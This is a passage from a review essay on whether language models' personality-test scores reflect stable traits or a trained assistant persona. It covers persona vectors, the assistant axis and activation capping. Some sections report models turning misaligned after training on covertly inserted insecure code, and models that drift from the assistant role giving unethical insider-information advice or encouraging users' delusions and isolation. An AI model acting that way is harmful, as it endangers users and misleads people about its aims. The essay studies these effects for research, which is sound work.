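Some of these effects persisted when a prompt asked for the opposite personality. In one task, models chose between machines that had been tested different amounts. The original Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine 74% of the time, and the Feeling version only 31%. When both were given a Thinking prompt, the Feeling version chose it 66% of the time, still less often than the original model, at 79%.

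The questionnaire was still a poor guide to how far behaviour had moved. Thinking prompts cut the share of Feeling answers to between 2% and 9% in the three models with reported results, while Thinking training cut it only to between 30% and 41% across all four. But training had the larger effect in the machine task, where it raised the original Llama model's figure by 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the prompt.

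## Is the consistency a stable trait or a rehearsed assistant persona?

The steadier scores of large, instruction-tuned models probably come more from the assistant persona than from a trait deeper in the model. The evidence is indirect, because studies of this persona inside models measured conversations and self-descriptions, not trait scores.

### Three explanations

A trait score could reflect a lasting disposition of the model, as a person's score is supposed to. The essay *On the functional self of LLMs* treats a stronger claim as an open research question, that models have a persistent "deep character" separate from both the trained assistant and any role a prompt assigns. Stability over time is some evidence for a disposition. According to *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), Bodroža and colleagues found stable and mostly prosocial traits in models such as GPT-4o and Llama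 3. But a trained character would also be stable over time unless someone retrained the model.

Alternatively, the scores could describe a character that the model plays by default. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role play is a useful way to understand language models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, develops this idea. It proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict what all kinds of people write, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a tuned model that rates the item "is considerate and kind to almost everyone" is predicting how the Assistant would answer.

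The best argument for the persona view comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also starts to express a wish to harm people. This mostly doesn't happen when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is the same. The difference makes sense if training changes the model's picture of the Assistant, since someone who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is just following instructions.

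The model may also have no stable core. Kovač and colleagues described language models in 2023 as superpositions of cultural perspectives, and Tosato and colleagues use this idea to explain the instability in PERSIST. They argue that training on text by countless authors produces a model that can simulate countless personalities, and that this flexibility may prevent any one of them from becoming a stable core. A short prompt can easily change a model's trait scores, which is consistent with this argument.

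These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Base models | Other assigned personas | Long conversations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting disposition | Similar profile, unless tuning created the disposition | Traces of the same profile in every role | Profile persists | Scores predict it, even outside the assistant role |
| Trained character | No default profile, but the materials for one | Profile changes with the role | Profile lasts while the conversation suits an assistant | Scores predict it only in the role, if the character describes itself accurately |
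| No stable core | No default profile | Profile changes with the role, and no role is special | Profile shifts with the topic | Scores predict it only in very similar contexts |

The last two explanations are the same for base models, but they differ on whether tuning gives the assistant character a special status or leaves it as just one more role.

### Other personas scale less predictably

An earlier workshop study, *Personality at Scale* (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, 2024), compared the assistant persona with six others, including a Buddhist monk, a teacher and people with depression or schizophrenia. Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters took the BFI and the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which has 100 yes-or-no items. Each model answered the items in 100 random orders at temperature 0.

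The assistant's scores became more desirable and less variable as models grew, especially on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The clinical personas didn't follow this pattern. For the depression persona, the variance of neuroticism fell and then rose again. For the schizophrenia persona, it spiked at around 32 billion parameters.

If larger size improved consistency in general, all the personas should have benefited, so these results suggest that part of the gain is specific to the assistant. But *LLMs and Personalities*, a related 2024 workshop paper by Tosato's team, found that larger models were more consistent across most personas, although it also reports that scaling was most predictable in the assistant persona.

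The Eysenck questionnaire includes a Lie scale, which asks about small faults that nearly everyone has, such as having once stolen a sweet. People who deny them all are probably trying to look good. In the assistant persona, larger models had higher and less variable Lie scores, as one would expect from a character that presents itself well. However, a chatbot that denies these faults may be telling the truth, and a score near the top of the scale has little room to vary.

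PERSIST repeated the persona comparison with more models. The Buddhist persona's answers varied less than the assistant's, and the schizophrenia persona's varied more (p < 0.05 for both). The abstract says that "misaligned personas" were more variable, but the results section reports an increase only for schizophrenia, not for the antisocial persona. (A chart also labels one of the clinical personas "Depression", although the methods section lists only the antisocial and schizophrenia profiles.)

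Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency could serve as a warning sign of misalignment. But when a model plays a person with disorganised thinking, erratic answers may be accurate, and a model that gave the same ratings 250 times could be playing the role badly.

The Buddhist result is evidence against attributing the consistency to assistant training alone, since developers don't train chatbots to be monks, yet this role was steadier than the default. One possible reason is that the monk's prompt was more detailed. In the workshop study, the assistant's description was a single sentence, "You are a helpful assistant", while the monk's filled two paragraphs and mentioned compassion, acceptance and inner peace. A model could answer many of the BFI items almost directly from such a description. If PERSIST used similar prompts, the comparison was partly between a vague role and a detailed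 one. However, the teacher's description was just as long, and PERSIST reports no significant change in variation for that persona. Giving the assistant an equally detailed description would show how much of the monk's extra consistency comes from detail.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for personas in a model's activations. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how they work. As in the activation scores of Ma and colleagues, the researchers compare average activations when a model shows a trait and when it doesn't. The persona vector $v$ is the difference between the two averages. To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations $h$ while it writes:

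$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Both prompts and further training can move a model along them. Marks and colleagues see this as evidence for their account, because it suggests that training changes a character much as a prompt does.

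In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the Big Five, with one vector for each end of each trait. The vectors were roughly at right angles to one another, so the researchers could combine traits by adding them. They report controlling personality as well as fine-tuning does.

Representing personas with straight lines is probably a simplification. *PersonaManifold* (2026) models personas as points on a curved surface and reports that distances along the surface predict how similarly personas behave better than straight-line distances do.

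Persona vectors show that a model has usable representations of traits, but not that it has the traits themselves, since a model needs a representation of cruelty to write a cruel character.

### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where a model's default character lies among the others it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and began with 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five different prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. A second model removed the responses that didn't fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get a vector for each role, and did the same for the model answering as itself.

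They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to professional ones, such as the evaluator and the reviewer. The default assistant was 3% of the way in from the professional end. On the other main directions it was nearer the middle, between 27% and 50% of the way in. The assistant axis, which is the average for the default assistant minus the average for the fully played roles, points in nearly the same direction as the first of these.

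The three models come from different companies, but the assistant has a similar, extreme position in each, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no role is special. An analysis of 240 traits gave a similar result, with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. The default characters also differed. Gemma's was calm and systematic, Qwen's was more like a teacher, and Llama's was warm and diplomatic.

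Steering models along the axis changed what they wrote. When a prompt cast Qwen as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally mentioned its developer. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in the same direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made models less likely to comply when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

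### What base models already contain

The researchers repeated part of the analysis on Gemma's base model and found nearly the same main directions as in the tuned model. Tuning therefore seems to have selected a position along directions that already existed. But the base model was processing responses written by the tuned model, so the result shows only that it can represent the characters, and it may not play them in the same way.

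Lu and colleagues took the assistant axis from tuned models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed phrases such as "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant made both models mention agreeable traits, such as being friendly and kind, more often. It also reduced mentions of extraverted and neurotic traits in Gemma and of openness in Llama.

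This is the closest the study comes to a Big Five profile. Higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism match the questionnaire scores of many tuned models, but lower openness conflicts with Han and colleagues' finding that openness was higher after tuning in six pairs of smaller models. The axis probably captures only part of how tuning changes a profile, though the two studies used different models, and one used free descriptions while the other used ratings.

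The base-model results suggest that the consistency comes from a trained character rather than a disposition that was there from the start. The base models could already write as a helpful professional, but they did so more often only when steered.

### Long conversations can move a model out of the role

If the assistant is a character, some conversations should keep a model in character better than others. To test this, Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, personal problems or the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations per topic for each combination of models.

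All three models stayed in the assistant's range during conversations about coding and writing. Conversations about personal problems and philosophical questions about AI moved them away from it, whichever model played the user. The models tended to shift when users disclosed something painful or demanded to know what it is like to be an AI. In some case studies, models far from the assistant's usual position encouraged delusions or social isolation.

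The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variance in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on what the user has just said. This looks more like a response to the situation than a gradual change of character.

A model can also return to the assistant role after leaving it. In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the assistant's range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. A tendency to return to a default after a disturbance is one thing people mean by a disposition. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that personas are stable regions, which would explain why a model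 returns to one.

A questionnaire can miss this kind of change. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had models play adults with different levels of ADHD symptoms and tested them during long conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the average self-reported score changed by no more than 0.2 points on the 36-point scale, but observer ratings of the high-symptom persona fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described it. Self-reported scores could stay stable like this if a model bases its questionnaire answers on the original description each time. The result concerns assigned personas, but a trained assistant could have a similarly fixed self-description.

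### Do these directions explain questionnaire scores?

Some studies connect activations to personality ratings, but not to the consistency of a model's default scores. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares trait directions in Qwen2.5 7B with human impressions of personality on 385 scales. Traits that go together in people's impressions tend to have similar directions in the model. This is good evidence that the model has learned how people think traits are related, and it could use those relationships to answer as any kind of person.

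*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examines questionnaire answers more directly. It assigns personas to the models and covers seven scales, which form 21 pairs. For each pair, the researchers used activations to predict how strongly the two scales would be related, then compared this with the relationship in the models' answers. The predicted and observed relationships correlated at 0.94 in a tuned Llama 8B and 0.84 in a base Qwen 14B. Activations therefore carry information about how answers on different scales are related, even without tuning. The two models come from different families, so the difference between their correlations doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

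The assistant axis would allow a direct test of where the consistency comes from. Lu and colleagues developed a way to stop a model from drifting too far, which they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's current position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 10, a model at 6 moves up to 10, and a model at 12 stays at 12. Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing scores on ability tests.

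A researcher could give the same model the BFI with shuffled and reworded items, with and without capping. If drift out of the assistant role causes some of the variation, capping should lower the question-level SD. Steering the model moderately away from the assistant should raise it and also change the average scores. If the trait scores belong to a deeper disposition, the averages should stay about the same despite this steering. The experiment would need a comparison with random directions of equal strength, because any disturbance to the activations can make answers erratic.

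### Average scores and the pattern between answers

A stable personality could appear in how answers correlate with each other as well as in their averages. Yuan (2026) measures the two separately in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*. GPT-4o answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas, with the items in different orders. For each completed questionnaire, Yuan calculated the Big Five scores and a matrix of correlations between its answers.

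The percentages in the results seem to describe how well each kind of information distinguishes the personas. Randomising the question order lowered the figure for the Big Five scores by 21%. The figure for the correlations fell by 42% when the questionnaires used different orders, but reached 84% when they used the same order, compared with 76% for the Big Five scores. Yuan concludes that the average scores are fairly robust, while the pattern of correlations depends on the "frame", here the order of the questions, and isn't an intrinsic property of the persona.

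Part of this could come from how the items were paired. To correlate two traits within a single questionnaire, an analyst has to pair each item for one trait with an item for the other. Suppose three extraversion items are rated 5, 3 and 1, and three agreeableness items are rated 4, 3 and 2. Paired in this order, the ratings correlate at 1. If the agreeableness items are reversed, the same ratings correlate at −1, while both averages stay at 3. If Yuan paired items by their position in the questionnaire, the correlations would change with the order even if GPT-4o's rating of each item stayed the same. Pairing the items by content, whatever their order, would remove this effect.

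Even without that problem, the result would cover only two assigned personas in one model. It is a reason not to infer a stable personality from stable averages, but it can't show whether the model has a trained assistant persona or no core personality. A test of that would have to include the default assistant.

### Preferences outside the assistant's replies

The best evidence for something beyond a played character comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a coin flip decides whether a user gives it a task it prefers, such as calculating the probability of a dice roll, or a harmful request. The text stopped just before the user announced the result. The model continued with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time.

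The model was completing the user's words, so a preference limited to the Assistant's replies shouldn't have affected the completion. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the text. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave both outcomes about equal probability, so the preference came from later training.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model as a whole may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. All of these make it harder to distinguish a role from a disposition, but they don't establish a "deep character" distinct from the Assistant, because the preferences match the Assistant's own.

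The assistant character can disappear completely when a prompt lacks the usual chat formatting. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats this way, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. Giving tuned models a personality questionnaire as plain text to complete would show whether their trait profile disappears too.

### Can a persona be a disposition?

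The distinction between a trait and a persona may be less sharp than it seems. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) defines personality as a stable set of dispositions and a persona as a role that a situation or prompt brings about. The default assistant fits neither definition well, because it is a role, but one that comes from training and appears without any instruction to play it.

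In ordinary language, a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even when it is dry. A nurse can be a patient person even if she became so through years of practice and loses her patience after three nights without sleep. By this standard, a chatbot that responds kindly in nearly all its conversations has a kind disposition, even though developers trained it to respond that way and a philosopher would call the result a character.

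To count as a stable trait, the consistency has to hold in the conditions people care about. Grief and the chatbot's own nature are ordinary topics, yet in Lu's experiments conversations about them moved models out of the assistant role. A company that chose a chatbot for emotional support because it scored high on agreeableness would be relying on that disposition where it is weakest. A single sentence in the system prompt can also replace the whole personality profile, whereas an actor who plays a villain usually remains a recognisable person offstage. The consistency is therefore a stable trait of the chatbot in settings where it stays in its role, but not of the underlying model in every setting.

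*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* proposes to define a model's personality as a distribution of scores, including both its mean and its variance. This removes the need for a single true score, but the distribution depends on which prompts are used. A sample of coding sessions would probably give a narrow distribution, and adding conversations about loneliness could widen it.

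Psychologists face a similar problem with people, who also behave differently at work and at home. They usually ask whether differences between people persist across situations. Someone more talkative than a colleague in meetings should also tend to be more talkative at parties. Researchers could apply the same standard to chatbots by measuring the agreeableness of many models after coding sessions and again after emotional conversations, using both questionnaires and ratings of what the models write. If the models kept roughly the same order, their differences would count as dispositions, even if every model's score changed. If the order changed completely, the scores taken after coding sessions would describe only how each model plays an assistant in that setting.
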